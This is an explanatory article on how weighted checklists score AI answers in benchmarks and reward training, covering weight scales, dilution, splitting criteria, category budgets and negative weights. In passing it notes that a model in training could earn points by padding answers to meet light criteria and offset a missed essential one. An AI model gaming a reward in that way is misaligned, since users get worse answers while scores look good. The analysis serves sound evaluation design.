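# Small and negative weights in checklist-style evaluation of AI answers

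## Weighted checklists and how they are scored

A weighted checklist is a method for grading answers that have no single correct form. Someone lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain and which mistakes would spoil it, then assigns points to each item. A grader checks the answer against one item at a time, and a formula combines the results into a single score. Since 2025, researchers have widely used the method to test large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on medical, legal, financial and tutoring questions. They also use it to train the models.

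Short factual questions do not need a weighted checklist. If the right answer is "gallium nitride", a program can look for those words. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ResearchRubrics*, tested "deep research" agents, which search the web at length and then write a report, often of 5,000 to 50,000 tokens (word fragments). These reports are harder to mark because many different reports could be good answers to a question such as what to consider before a career change.

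Long answers can be graded more quickly without a checklist. People can vote for the better of two, or a language model can give each one an overall mark out of ten. In *PRBench*, a test of legal and financial advice, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) object that votes are noisy and hard to interpret, so a developer learns little about what to fix. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested overall marks against checklists by having language models of several sizes compare clinician-approved medical answers with deliberately worsened copies. Models of every size picked the better answer more often with a checklist, and the smallest gained most. The test suits checklists rather well, since many of the worsened copies had lost specific facts or warnings, and checklists are good at catching missing content.

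### Criteria, judges and verdicts

A criterion is a statement that an answer either meets or does not meet. The criteria for one prompt make up its checklist, which most papers call a rubric. In one sample task from Akyürek and colleagues, a lawyer wants the best defence strategy for a client in New Hampshire who filmed a police officer during a search without a warrant and now faces a felony wiretapping charge. An answer earns 10 points if it cites *Glik v. Cunniffe*, a 2011 decision, as the prevailing law in that federal circuit, and 3 points if it suggests putting the lawyer's arguments to the prosecutor before filing a motion to dismiss. It loses points if it mentions *State v. Gerring*, a criterion the checklist places in the "detrimental" band, which runs from −4 to −7.

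The last of these is a negative criterion, or penalty. It describes a fault, so an answer that meets it loses points. This is easy to get backwards. Gunjal and colleagues give two examples of negative criteria, each with a weight of −1. One describes a fault (the answer does not mention a certain risk), but the other describes the absence of a fault (the answer must not make a certain false assumption). If the second is read literally, an answer loses a point for avoiding the false assumption.

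The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and its decision, called a verdict, is normally 1 for met and 0 for not met. Most benchmarks use a language model as the judge because there are so many criteria to check. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well models tutor high-school students, has 15,220 for every model added. Its judge agreed with human experts at a rate of 0.78, compared with 0.75 among the experts themselves. Judges also differ enormously in price. *MOREBENCH* (2025), which grades reasoning about moral dilemmas, uses a judge that cost $1.91 to validate. The most accurate judge cost $156.12 and scored about one point higher on a 100-point accuracy measure.

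Some benchmarks allow half credit. Sharma and colleagues let the judge return 1, 0.5 or 0, and the best system scored 67.7%. When they counted every 0.5 as 0, it scored 61.5%. Agreement between the judge and human experts was roughly 20 percentage points lower with three options than with two. Most benchmarks use yes-or-no verdicts, and the arithmetic below assumes them.

### The basic score

The number of points attached to a criterion is its weight. Add up the weights of all the criteria that the answer meets, penalties included, and divide by the attainable points, which are the sum of the positive weights:

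score = (sum of weight × verdict over all criteria) ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

A checklist with two criteria weighted 5.00, five weighted 1.00 and one weighted −5.00 has 15 attainable points. An answer that meets one of the 5.00 criteria and three of the 1.00 criteria, and avoids the error, scores 8 of 15, or 0.53. If the same answer makes the error, it scores 3 of 15, or 0.20.

Srinivasa and colleagues, Akyürek and colleagues, and Sharma and colleagues all use this formula. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides by the sum of all the weights instead, which gives the same score as long as no weight is negative. Benchmarks with penalties differ in what they divide by and in whether a total below zero counts as zero.

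A model's benchmark score is the average of its scores on all prompts. Each prompt counts equally, regardless of the length of its checklist. TutorBench checklists have between 3 and 39 criteria.

Weights are optional. ResearchQA, a set of 21,400 research questions described in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), scores an answer by the share of criteria it meets. Each question has about 7.5 criteria, and a core finding counts as much as a citation check. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) also gives one point per criterion, but it instructs the judge that an acceptable answer need not meet them all, because one reply can give a struggling student only limited help, so the judge also records whether the answer met at least one. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a poor answer, as it would on most checklists.

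### The weight scales in use

Akyürek and colleagues follow the scoring method of HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their weights are whole numbers from −10 to 10, excluding zero, and fall into six named bands. Elements weighted 8 to 10 are necessary for an answer to address the prompt adequately, those weighted 4 to 7 materially improve it, and those weighted 1 to 3 are optional extras. The negative bands mirror these, with the lowest reserved for errors that make the whole answer invalid or harmful. *L2-Bench* (2026), on language teaching, uses the same range with looser guidance, giving 10 for essential criteria, 5 for important but not central ones, and 2 for those that are nice to have. For example, a complete 45-minute lesson plan is worth 10 points, and language at the right level for the learners is worth 9.

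Sharma and colleagues weight criteria from −5 to 5. Criteria weighted 4 or 5 are mandatory, and an answer that lacks one is "fundamentally flawed"; those weighted 1 to 3 are optional. The scoring formula ignores this distinction, however. A mandatory criterion adds its 4 or 5 points to the same sum as every other criterion, so an answer that misses one can make up the points by meeting enough optional criteria.

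*MOREBENCH* uses a scale from −3 to 3, where 1, 2 and 3 mean slightly important, important and critically important, and −1, −2 and −3 mean slightly detrimental, detrimental and critically detrimental. TutorBench gives a critical criterion a weight of 5, a non-critical one a weight of 1, and a serious fault a weight of −5, for example giving away the final answer when the student should only get a hint. It has no weight between 1 and 5, so an expert who finds a point moderately important has to choose between two values that differ fivefold.

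*Autorubric* (2026) reports that ResearcherBench, a set of 65 questions about AI research, uses weights of 1 to 3 and no penalties. Gunjal and colleagues use four labels, which their instructions tie to numbers: 5 for Essential, 3 or 4 for Important, 1 or 2 for Optional, and −1 or −2 for Pitfall, which marks common mistakes.

| Checklist | Described by | Heaviest | Lightest positive | Penalties |
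|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRBench | Akyürek and colleagues | 10 | 1 | −1 to −10 |
| L2-Bench | *L2-Bench* | 10 | 2 ("nice to have") | −2 to −10 |
| ResearchRubrics | Sharma and colleagues | 5 | 1 | −1 to −5 |
| TutorBench | Srinivasa and colleagues | 5 | 1 | −5 only |
| MoReBench | *MOREBENCH* | 3 | 1 | −1 to −3 |
| ResearcherBench | *Autorubric* | 3 | 1 | none |
| Rubrics as Rewards, as generated | Gunjal and colleagues | 5 | 1 | −1 or −2 |

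The ratios between weights on the same checklist, and the number of criteria at each weight, matter more than the absolute numbers. Doubling every weight on a checklist leaves every score unchanged, because the attainable points double too. A weight of 10 in PRBench therefore can't be read as twice a weight of 5 in TutorBench.

That second part can differ a great deal between scales that look alike. In ResearcherBench 14% of the criteria have the top weight of 3 and 35% have a weight of 1. In *MOREBENCH* about 33% have the top weight and only 13% have a weight of 1. Simple arithmetic on these shares puts the lightest criteria at about 20% of all positive points in ResearcherBench and about 6% in *MOREBENCH*. So "light criteria" can be a fifth of what a model is working for, or close to a rounding error, on the same three steps. (Penalties are rarer still in *MOREBENCH*, fewer than one criterion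 in ten, and most of them are at −3.)

### Who sets the weights

In most of these benchmarks, the person who writes a criterion also weights it. Akyürek and colleagues recruited 182 professionals. The lawyers had a law degree, and the finance experts had a master's degree, a CFA charter or at least six years of experience. To keep the numbers consistent, each expert first picks one of the six bands and then a number inside it. *MOREBENCH* drew on 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy, and a second expert reviewed each checklist. Sharma and colleagues use "expert" more loosely, for someone with a strong background in science or engineering who is familiar with the topic but not necessarily a specialist in it.

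Reviewers mostly check the criteria and say little about the weights. Independent experts who reviewed the PRBench checklists agreed with 93.9% of the criteria, but they were judging whether each criterion was well constructed, accurate and relevant. An expert could agree that an answer should mention a point and still think a weight of 10 is far too high for it.

Training needs many more prompts than testing, so a language model often writes the training checklists and sets their weights. Gunjal and colleagues used a model to write checklists for about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, with a reference answer as a guide. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood, the model gave a weight of 5 to recommending about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours and a weight of 2 to saying what one of the laboratory values indicates.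 *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) also uses a language model to turn each training prompt into a list of weighted criteria, with instructions to test one thing per criterion and avoid overlap.

Those weights may not be used in training. For the version of their method that adds up separate verdicts, Gunjal and colleagues dropped the generated numbers and set one value per label by hand: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall, with pitfalls reworded so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. This raised a pitfall's weight from at most two fifths of an essential item's to nine tenths. Neither figure is obviously wrong, which suggests that weights are largely a matter of convention.

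### Ranking, selection and reward

The most visible use of the score is to rank models. Srinivasa and colleagues evaluated 16 models in 2025 and put Gemini 2.5 Pro first with 55.65% and GPT-5 second with 55.33%, a gap much smaller than the margin of error of about one point on each score. Chen and colleagues use the score to compare drafts by the same agent, and found that reports often covered less of the checklist after a revision.

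People also use the score to decide which material to keep. TutorBench contains only questions on which at least three of five models scored below 50%, so the weights helped determine which questions were included. For training, Gunjal and colleagues cite earlier work that uses checklists to choose preference pairs, each made up of a better and a worse answer, from which a model learns the difference.

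The third and most direct use is in reinforcement learning. The policy is the model being trained, which produces the answers, and the reward is the number each answer receives. Training makes answers with a high reward more likely. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each prompt from a small open model, had a judge grade them against the checklist, and used the grades as the reward.

Whether a score reflects an answer's quality and whether training on that score misdirects a model are separate questions that can have different answers. A score can be wrong about quality if, for instance, several light criteria make up for a missing essential point, or a single penalty gives an otherwise good answer a low score. In a test, a badly chosen weight ranks some model a few places too high or too low, but in training it applies to every answer the policy produces, and the policy changes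 in response.

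## What a weight of 5.00 or 1.00 does to a single score

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Can I take ibuprofen with a blood thinner?" The made-up checklist below has the same weights as the 15-point example above.

| Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 5.00 | States that the combination raises the risk of bleeding |
| 5.00 | Advises the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first |
| 1.00 | Names paracetamol (acetaminophen) as a common alternative |
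| 1.00 | Lists warning signs of bleeding, such as black stools |
| 1.00 | Points out that some cold remedies also contain ibuprofen |
| 1.00 | Mentions that naproxen carries a similar risk |
| 1.00 | Asks which blood thinner the user takes |
| −5.00 | Gives a dose of ibuprofen to take anyway |

Answer X is two sentences long. It states the bleeding risk, tells the user to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and says nothing else. Answer Y is longer and states the bleeding risk and all five extras, but never tells the user to ask anyone. Neither answer gives a dose, so the penalty applies to neither.

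Both answers score 10 of 15, or 0.67. Anyone who considers the advice to ask first essential would prefer X, and the score doesn't reflect that. The result also depends heavily on the ratio between the weights:

| Heavy weight : light weight | Answer X | Answer Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.29 | 0.86 | Y |
| 3 : 1 | 0.55 | 0.73 | Y |
| 5 : 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | tie |
| 10 : 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | X |

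With equal weights, Y scores three times as high as X, because Y meets six of the seven positive criteria and X meets two. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives a starker example. One answer correctly says that the capital of France is Paris. Another gets the capital wrong but scores higher with equal weights because it has a heading and a friendly closing.

### How many light criteria offset a heavy one

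Suppose one answer meets a heavy criterion of weight H that a second answer misses, while the second meets k more light criteria of weight L, and the answers are otherwise scored the same. Compared with the first, the second answer gains k × L points and loses H. Both totals are divided by the same number, so the second answer scores higher if k is greater than H/L and ties if they are equal. With weights of 5.00 and 1.00, five light criteria offset one heavy criterion, which is why X and Y tie. In the France example, any weight above 2 for the correct capital would put the correct answer ahead, provided the heading and the closing are the wrong answer's only advantages.

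The rule makes it possible to check a scale against its instructions. Offsetting one of the heaviest criteria would take ten of the lightest in *PRBench*, five in *TutorBench* and only three in *MOREBENCH*. *MOREBENCH*'s instructions describe an answer that misses a criterion weighted 3 as "fundamentally flawed or incomplete", and a criterion weighted 1 as a "nice-to-have" that doesn't significantly change overall quality. Three nice-to-haves therefore cancel a fundamental flaw, which is hard to reconcile with either description. In practice, light criteria are so scarce in *MOREBENCH* that meeting all of them would offset only about an eighth of the heaviest.

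If the light weights on a checklist add up to less than one heavy weight, no combination of light criteria can make up for a missed heavy one, and the light criteria only separate answers that score the same on the heavy ones. In the worked checklist, the five light criteria add up to 5.00, exactly the weight of one heavy criterion. Raising the heavy weight to 6.00 or removing one light criterion would put X ahead.

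Decision theorists call this kind of scoring compensatory. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) explains that a compensatory method lets strength on one dimension make up for weakness on another, whereas under a non-compensatory method a poor result on any critical dimension limits the total. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies the idea to training checklists, where an answer that misses a critical criterion can recover the lost reward by meeting easier ones. A light criterion is not necessarily easy to meet, though, so the offset rule gives the number of light criteria needed but not whether a model can meet that many.

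*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called failure score retention. A panel of five simulated experts votes on which criteria are essential. The measure is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep after failing exactly one of those criteria and getting everything else right. On the worked checklist it is 0.75, because the failure loses 5 of 20 points. The formula adds the size of the penalty to the 15 attainable points, so avoiding the error counts as something the answer got right. Answer Y, whose only failure is on an essential criterion, keeps 0.67 under the ordinary formula.

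### Ratios, dilution and splitting

*LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a test of deep research agents on everyday and professional questions, uses weights between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.1. Since only ratios matter, a 0.5 next to a 0.1 has the same effect as a 5.00 next to a 1.00. Adding the same amount to every weight, however, changes the ratio. Adding 5 to the worked checklist's positive weights gives 10.00 and 6.00, and the tie becomes 0.40 for X and 0.80 for Y. An expert who raises every weight by the same amount to show that every criterion is important therefore makes the light criteria count for much more relative to the heavy ones.

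A heavy criterion can also lose influence when other criteria are added, even if its own weight stays the same. Each 5.00 criterion on the worked checklist has a weight share of 5/15, or 33%. Adding five more extras at 1.00 lowers the share to 5/20, or 25%, and with twenty extras in total it is 17%. The score for Answer X, which hasn't changed, drops from 0.67 to 0.50 and then to 0.33. The average weight share on a checklist with n positive criteria is 1/n, whatever the weights are. Wang and colleagues use an average of 19.8 criteria per task, so the average share there is about 5%.

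If two answers both meet the new criteria, or both miss them, dilution shrinks the gap between their scores on that prompt but doesn't change their order. An answer that meets both heavy criteria beats an otherwise identical answer that meets only one by 0.33 on the original checklist and by 0.25 after the first five additions. The smaller gap still matters when a benchmark averages over prompts, because a serious omission on this prompt now counts less against a model in the final ranking.

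Splitting a criterion has a similar effect but is harder to notice, because the checklist covers the same ground as before. Suppose the author replaces "names paracetamol as a common alternative" with two criteria at 1.00, "names an alternative painkiller" and "names paracetamol". The requirement's share of the points nearly doubles, from 1 of 15 to 2 of 16. Answer Y rises to 0.69 and X falls to 0.63, which breaks their tie even though neither answer has changed. Splitting a heavy criterion has a larger effect. If the bleeding warning becomes two criteria at 5.00, one for the interaction and one for its result, its share of the points rises from a third to half.

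Checklist writers have good reason to split compound criteria, since a single yes-or-no verdict gives no partial credit. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) includes advice to break up most criteria that contain the word "and". For example, a criterion that asks for George Washington as the first US president and for his two terms should become two criteria. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) follows the same policy, but also requires each fact to appear in only one criterion, because repeating a fact makes a single error lower the score more than it should.

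When a criterion is split in two, the simplest safeguard is to divide its original weight between the parts. A criterion worth 5.00 becomes two worth 2.50, and the requirement keeps its share of the score. Some scales don't allow this. On *TutorBench*, the only positive weights are 5 and 1, so splitting a critical requirement in two gives it a total of 10, 6 or 2 points.

Sharing out the weight still leaves the scores open to change. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, tested this on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. They took each criterion that bundled several requirements, worth P points, and rewrote it as N criteria worth P/N each. The same grader then marked the same answers again. The results depended on the wording of the bundle:

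- "At least one of the following" gives full credit for a single match, so splitting lowers the score. On the affected conversations it fell by 8.4 points out of 100 with one grader and by 15.9 with another. In 52 of the 219 bundles they could take apart, the answer had met exactly one part, which earned all of the points before the split and only a fraction of them afterwards.
- "All of the following" gives nothing for a partial match, so splitting raises the score. The gain on the affected conversations was 18.9 points.

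Neither change altered the order of the six models they compared, so this is better evidence about absolute scores than about rankings. It also doesn't show that the split version is fairer. As Dixit and Hosseini point out, whoever wrote a criterion may have meant "at least one of". For example, someone who asks for an alternative to ibuprofen needs only one good suggestion, so an answer that lists four isn't four times as good.

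Duplicates are harder to handle when several people or models write parts of the same checklist. Wang and colleagues merge repeated checks, and *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instructs the model that writes its checklists not to split one repeated pattern into near-identical criteria. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) instead asks a model to write criteria from several roles, then deletes exact duplicates but keeps similar criteria, on the grounds that agreement between roles can be a sign of importance. That is reasonable if the roles are independent, but it makes the number of similar criteria a second, unstated weight. Raising the weight of a single criterion to reflect the agreement would have the same effect and would be visible to anyone reading the checklist.

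### When a light criterion is worth including

A light criterion describes something that makes an answer a little better, while an irrelevant one describes something that makes no difference to the user and should have no weight. For example, "States the year in which ibuprofen first went on sale" would be irrelevant on the worked checklist. At a weight of 1.00, it would offset a fifth of the points lost by omitting the bleeding warning, and a model could earn that point by padding its answer.

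Aich and colleagues sort criteria into five levels: core, adjacent, background, general and irrelevant. For an audit of emergency heart care, compliance with ECG timing is core, while the report's structure and prose are general. They flag any irrelevant criterion. A general criterion can reasonably stay on the checklist with a light weight, since a badly organised audit is harder to use. Wang and colleagues leave out criteria with a weight of zero.

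Light criteria are most useful when answers do equally well on the essential ones. Answer Z is clearly better than X because it states the bleeding risk, tells the user to ask first, names paracetamol, lists the warning signs and mentions cold remedies. On a checklist with only the two heavy criteria, both would score 1.00, but with the five extras Z scores 0.87 and X scores 0.67. As models improve and more of them meet the essential criteria, more comparisons depend on details like these.

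Light criteria can be used this way without letting them offset heavy ones. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) does this with a kind of gate, counting additional criteria only once an answer has met the essential ones. A light criterion also has to separate answers that the other criteria don't. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) recommends removing criteria that add almost nothing to this separation. On the worked checklist, "mentions that naproxen carries a similar risk" would be a candidate for removal if every answer that met it also met the criterion about cold remedies.

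### Category budgets in MBABench-2.0

Dilution becomes severe when a checklist has over a hundred criteria. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues faced this problem with MBABench-2.0, the benchmark in *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (2026). Agents build 101 financial spreadsheets from scratch, and the checklist has 129 criteria, of which 105 to 126 apply to any one task. Only three concern the accuracy and completeness of the results, while 36 concern formatting, such as right-aligned numbers and consistent column widths.

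Finance experts first assigned each criterion to one of four importance levels, each with a base weight. Twelve criteria are "ultra important" and get 12 points each, 41 are "highly important" and get 5, 52 are "important" and get 2, and 24 are "not absolutely crucial" and get 1. If the score just added these up, the total would be 477 points, and getting the calculations right, an ultra important criterion, would be worth 2.5% of the score.

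The experts therefore also gave each of 12 categories a fixed budget, and the criteria in a category share it in proportion to their base weights:

weight = (base weight × discount) ÷ (sum of base weight × discount in the category) × category budget

The discount is 0.35 for nine criteria that an agent can largely meet by keeping or restating content already in the workbook it received, and 1 for all the others. The budgets are listed below, with the average per criterion calculated from them.

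| Category | Criteria | Budget | Average per criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3 | 19.0% | 6.33% |
| Structure | 27 | 14.0% | 0.52% |
| Error checks | 14 | 13.0% | 0.93% |
| Formulas | 10 | 12.0% | 1.20% |
| Formatting | 36 | 9.5% | 0.26% |
| Potential dangers | 9 | 8.0% | 0.89% |
| Assumptions | 7 | 7.0% | 1.00% |
| Flexibility | 5 | 6.5% | 1.30% |
| Documentation | 10 | 4.0% | 0.40% |
| Outputs and summary | 4 | 4.0% | 1.00% |
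| Purpose and scope | 1 | 2.0% | 2.00% |
| Rounding | 3 | 1.0% | 0.33% |

The accuracy category has 19.0% of the total weight, split among one criterion with a base weight of 12 and two with a base weight of 5. Correct calculations, the criterion with a base weight of 12, therefore gets 12/22 of that 19.0%, or 10.36%, the largest weight on the checklist. The smallest weight, 0.08%, belongs to saving the workbook in a standard Excel format, a discounted criterion in the formatting category, which has many criteria.

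A discounted criterion keeps more of its weight than the discount factor alone implies, because the discount also shrinks the sum that the formula divides by. In the assumptions category, keeping all assumptions in one place is a highly important criterion with a discount. Its final weight is 1.03%, compared with 2.31% without the discount, so it keeps about 45% of its weight rather than 35%. Driving every date from a single cell is also highly important but has no discount, and its weight is 2.94%. If a criterion doesn't apply to a task, its share goes to the others in its category, so the category's total weight stays the same.

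Category budgets limit the damage from both dilution and splitting. Adding ten formatting criteria would reduce the weight of the existing formatting criteria but leave accuracy's weight at 19.0%. On the worked checklist, a budget of 80% for the two heavy criteria and 20% for the extras gives X 0.80 and Y 0.60, however many extras the author adds, as long as Y meets them all. Splitting still shifts weight within a category, where a requirement covered by two criteria gains weight at the expense of the others.

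The drawback is that an importance level no longer means the same thing across the checklist. Within a category, one ultra important criterion weighs as much as six important ones, if none has a discount. Between categories, a criterion can weigh less than one at a lower level. A structure that fits the spreadsheet's purpose is ultra important but worth 2.0%, while the single date cell, one level lower, is worth 2.94%. Naming the source of each assumption is at the lowest level and worth 0.59%. Keeping full precision in intermediate calculations is two levels higher but worth 0.56%, because the whole rounding category is worth only 1.0%. These reversals follow from the experts' view that some categories matter less than others, but a reader who sees only the labels would get the order wrong.

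*PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that edit PowerPoint slides, limits the total deduction for failing non-critical criteria to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This addresses the same counting problem as MBABench-2.0, but with one number instead of twelve.

Whether grouping criteria makes scores more accurate is less clear. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) compared a flat weighted sum with scoring through a hierarchy of groups, using the same criteria and verdicts for both, and found no consistent improvement from the hierarchy. Budgets may matter more on a checklist as uneven as MBABench-2.0, which has 36 criteria in one category and one in another, but the result is a reason not to assume that a more elaborate formula is better.

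Even with these budgets, an agent that returns the input workbook unchanged generally scores around 50%, according to Poeltl and colleagues, because so many criteria concern structure and format. A workbook with wrong results that met every other criterion would score almost 90%. They therefore also report a pass rate, which requires correct calculations and allows only a few violations at each importance level. The best agent passes 16% of the tasks.

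## What a negative weight does to a score

Subtracting points for a mistake sounds simple, but benchmarks do it in different ways, and the choice of method can change a score as much as the mistake itself. The ibuprofen checklist has 15 attainable points and one penalty of −5.00, for giving a dose to take anyway. Here are four ways to score it:

- Subtraction: add up the points, take off 5 if the answer gives a dose, and divide by 15.
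- Clipping: do the same, then replace any score below 0 by 0.
- Rewording: turn the penalty into a positive criterion worth 5 points, "does not give a dose of ibuprofen to take anyway", and divide by 20.
- Signed sum: subtract as before, but divide by the sum of all the weights with their signs, which is 15 − 5 = 10.

| Answer | Subtraction | Clipping | Rewording | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
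| Perfect answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| X (both heavy criteria, no extras) | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| X plus the error | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Two light criteria plus the error | −0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | −0.30 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

Dividing by the signed sum of the weights doesn't work. X gets full marks without meeting any of the five extras, and a perfect answer scores 1.5. More penalties make the problem worse. With three penalties of −5.00, the weights add up to 0, so the score is undefined because it requires dividing by zero. With four, they add up to −5, so a perfect answer scores −3 and an answer that only makes the four errors scores 4.

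In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen and colleagues divide by the sum of all the weights, positive and negative, only in a simplified formula. For their results, they divide by the sum of the positive weights alone, because an answer can at best avoid a penalty, which adds nothing to its total.

### Rewording keeps the order of answers to one prompt

Rewording looks more generous than subtraction, since an empty answer gets a quarter of the points. On a single prompt, though, it puts answers in exactly the same order. To see why, let A be the attainable points and P the total size of the penalties. An answer earns G points from the positive criteria and loses L points to penalties. Its score under subtraction is

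s = (G − L) ÷ A

After rewording, the answer earns P − L points for the faults it avoids, out of a new total of A + P:

r = (G + P − L) ÷ (A + P)

The first formula gives G − L = A × s, so

r = (A × s + P) ÷ (A + P)

A and P are the same for every answer to the prompt, so r and s rank the answers in the same order, with the same ties. On the worked checklist, r = 0.75 × s + 0.25, so every difference between answers shrinks by a quarter, and the error lowers X's score by 25 points out of 100 instead of 33. Either method works for picking the best of several answers to one question.

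The proof depends on two conditions. First, the verdicts have to stay the same after rewording, but a judge might not treat "gives a dose" and "does not give a dose" as exact opposites. Second, the same list of penalties has to apply to every answer.

*Beyond Fluency* (Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues, 2026) doesn't meet the second condition. It tests four models on 31 prompts about the Saudi dialect. For example, a phrase that literally means "may God whiten your face" is a high compliment, and a weak model may explain it as a remark about skin colour. Native speakers write the positive criteria before they see any answers. Human scorers then add a penalty for every error they find in each model's answer. Subtraction still works, because the attainable points are the same for all four models, but there is no shared list of penalties to reword. The comparison also depends on how closely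 the scorers read, since a stricter reading of one model's answer will turn up more errors to penalise.

Akyürek and colleagues get the effect of rewording criteria without changing their text. Their "min-normalised" score subtracts the lowest possible total from both the answer's total and the attainable points, which gives the same formula as r. They use it to compare models within categories such as legal accuracy, because some prompts have only penalties in a category, and the ordinary formula doesn't separate the models in those cases.

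Their more general reason is that, under subtraction, the score depends on whether an expert writes the same requirement as the presence of a problem or as its absence. X scores 0.67 if the checklist penalises including the dose and 0.75 if it rewards leaving it out. The min-normalised score is 0.75 either way.

### What changes in an average

Subtraction and rewording can produce different rankings of models when a benchmark averages scores over many prompts. Suppose a test has two prompts, the ibuprofen question and another with no penalties. Under subtraction, the first model scores 0.80 and 0.40, and the second scores 0.40 and 0.75, so the first model leads on average, 0.60 to 0.575. With the same answers, rewording raises the ibuprofen scores to 0.85 and 0.55 and doesn't change the other two scores, so the second model leads, 0.65 to 0.625.

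The lead changes because scores on the ibuprofen question can range from −0.33 to 1 under subtraction, but only from 0 to 1 under rewording. Subtraction therefore gives prompts with large penalties more influence on the average. That may be good, since experts presumably write large penalties where mistakes do the most harm, but the amount of extra influence results from the formula rather than an expert's choice.

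Rewording also gives points to an empty answer. It gets 0.25 on the worked checklist, and would get 0.50 if the penalties added up to as much as the positive weights. A model that refuses to answer, or whose answer the system cuts off, would then get the same score as one that earned half the available points.

*Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example of high scores alongside frequent faults. The researchers tested 30 models on cases from the records of 405 patients with nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat, and scored five dimensions separately. Two of these, safety and faithfulness to the patient's record, use requirements that an answer either meets or breaks, with no penalties. An answer that makes no claims about the patient can't make an unsupported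 one, so some of these points are easy to get.

Overall safety scores ranged from 77.5 to 97.1 out of 100, but in staging, which means working out how far the cancer has spread, the median model broke at least one safety requirement in 87.7% of cases. Scores can stay high despite these violations because a case has about 4.5 safety criteria on average, so an answer that breaks one of them still scores nearly 80. Zhang and colleagues report the violation rate next to the score, and the violation rate is probably more useful for deciding whether to trust a model with patients.

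Credit for avoided faults can also affect other measures. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen et al.) measures how much of a report's good content an agent loses when revising it, and counts each avoided fault as something the first draft got right. If a draft meets ten positive criteria and avoids two faults, and the revision spoils three of the ten, the loss is 3 of 12, or 25%. If the avoided faults weren't counted, the loss would be 3 of 10, or 30%.

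Checklists with only penalties need a separate rule, because the subtraction formula would divide by 0. *Autorubric* starts the score at 1 and lowers it in proportion to the penalties that apply, which is what the rewording formula gives when A is 0. An odd side effect is that an empty answer scores 1 on a checklist whose only criterion is a penalty, but scores 0 if the checklist's author adds a single positive criterion at 1.00, because the ordinary formula then applies.

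*LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, computes separate scores for six dimensions, such as legal accuracy and safety. It deals with the problem by dropping a question from a dimension's average if the question has no positive criteria in that dimension. An answer that triggers a penalty on such a question loses points overall, but the penalty doesn't affect the dimension score.

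### Clipping before or after averaging

Suppose a model scores 0.8 on one prompt and −0.6 on another, for an average of 0.1. If the benchmark clips negative scores to 0 before averaging, the average is 0.4. A second model that scores 0.3 on both prompts averages 0.3 either way, so clipping moves it from first place to second.

Clipping each answer's score at 0 can only raise a model's average, and the increase is largest for models with the worst failures. Clipping also hides differences between bad answers, because further errors don't lower a score that is already 0. On the worked checklist, an answer that meets two light criteria but makes the error scores the same as an empty one.

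The evaluations discussed here have settled on different rules:

| Evaluation | Divides by | If the total is below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues (law and finance) | positive weights | kept for each answer; only a model's final average is clipped |
| *Autorubric* (general framework) | positive weights | each answer is clipped |
| Zhang and colleagues (cancer care) | number of criteria | each dimension of each answer is clipped |
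| Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (Saudi dialect) | positive weights | kept |
| Chen and colleagues, *LEXRUBRIC* (Chinese law) | positive weights | kept |
| Chen and colleagues, *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (report revision) | positive weights | kept |

Akyürek and colleagues, following HealthBench, average a model's scores over all prompts and clip only that average. An answer that scores below 0 therefore keeps its full negative score in the average, and clipping changes nothing for a model whose average is above 0.

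Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues deliberately keep negative scores. They argue that a response that gives a wrong answer and adds fabrications is misleading, which is worse than unhelpful, and should therefore score below 0. Ten of the 124 scores were negative, and each of the four models had at least one. GPT-5.6 had both the highest score, 88.9%, and the lowest, −44.8%.

Clipping negative scores to 0 could have changed the ranking of Kimi K3, which leads with an average of 53.1%, and GPT-5.6, which has 52.6%. Raising GPT-5.6's worst score, −44.8%, to 0 would add 1.45 points to its average, and it has two more negative scores. Kimi K3 has two negative scores, neither below −21.2%, so it could gain at most 1.37 points. The gap would narrow, and GPT-5.6 might come out ahead. One reason not to clip is that someone choosing a model for customers in Saudi Arabia would probably want to know about the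 −44.8%.

In *LEXRUBRIC*, the weakest model averaged −0.02% on the consultation questions in a subset of hard cases, because its penalties slightly outweighed the points it earned. If Chen and colleagues had clipped each answer's score at zero, the average could not have been negative.

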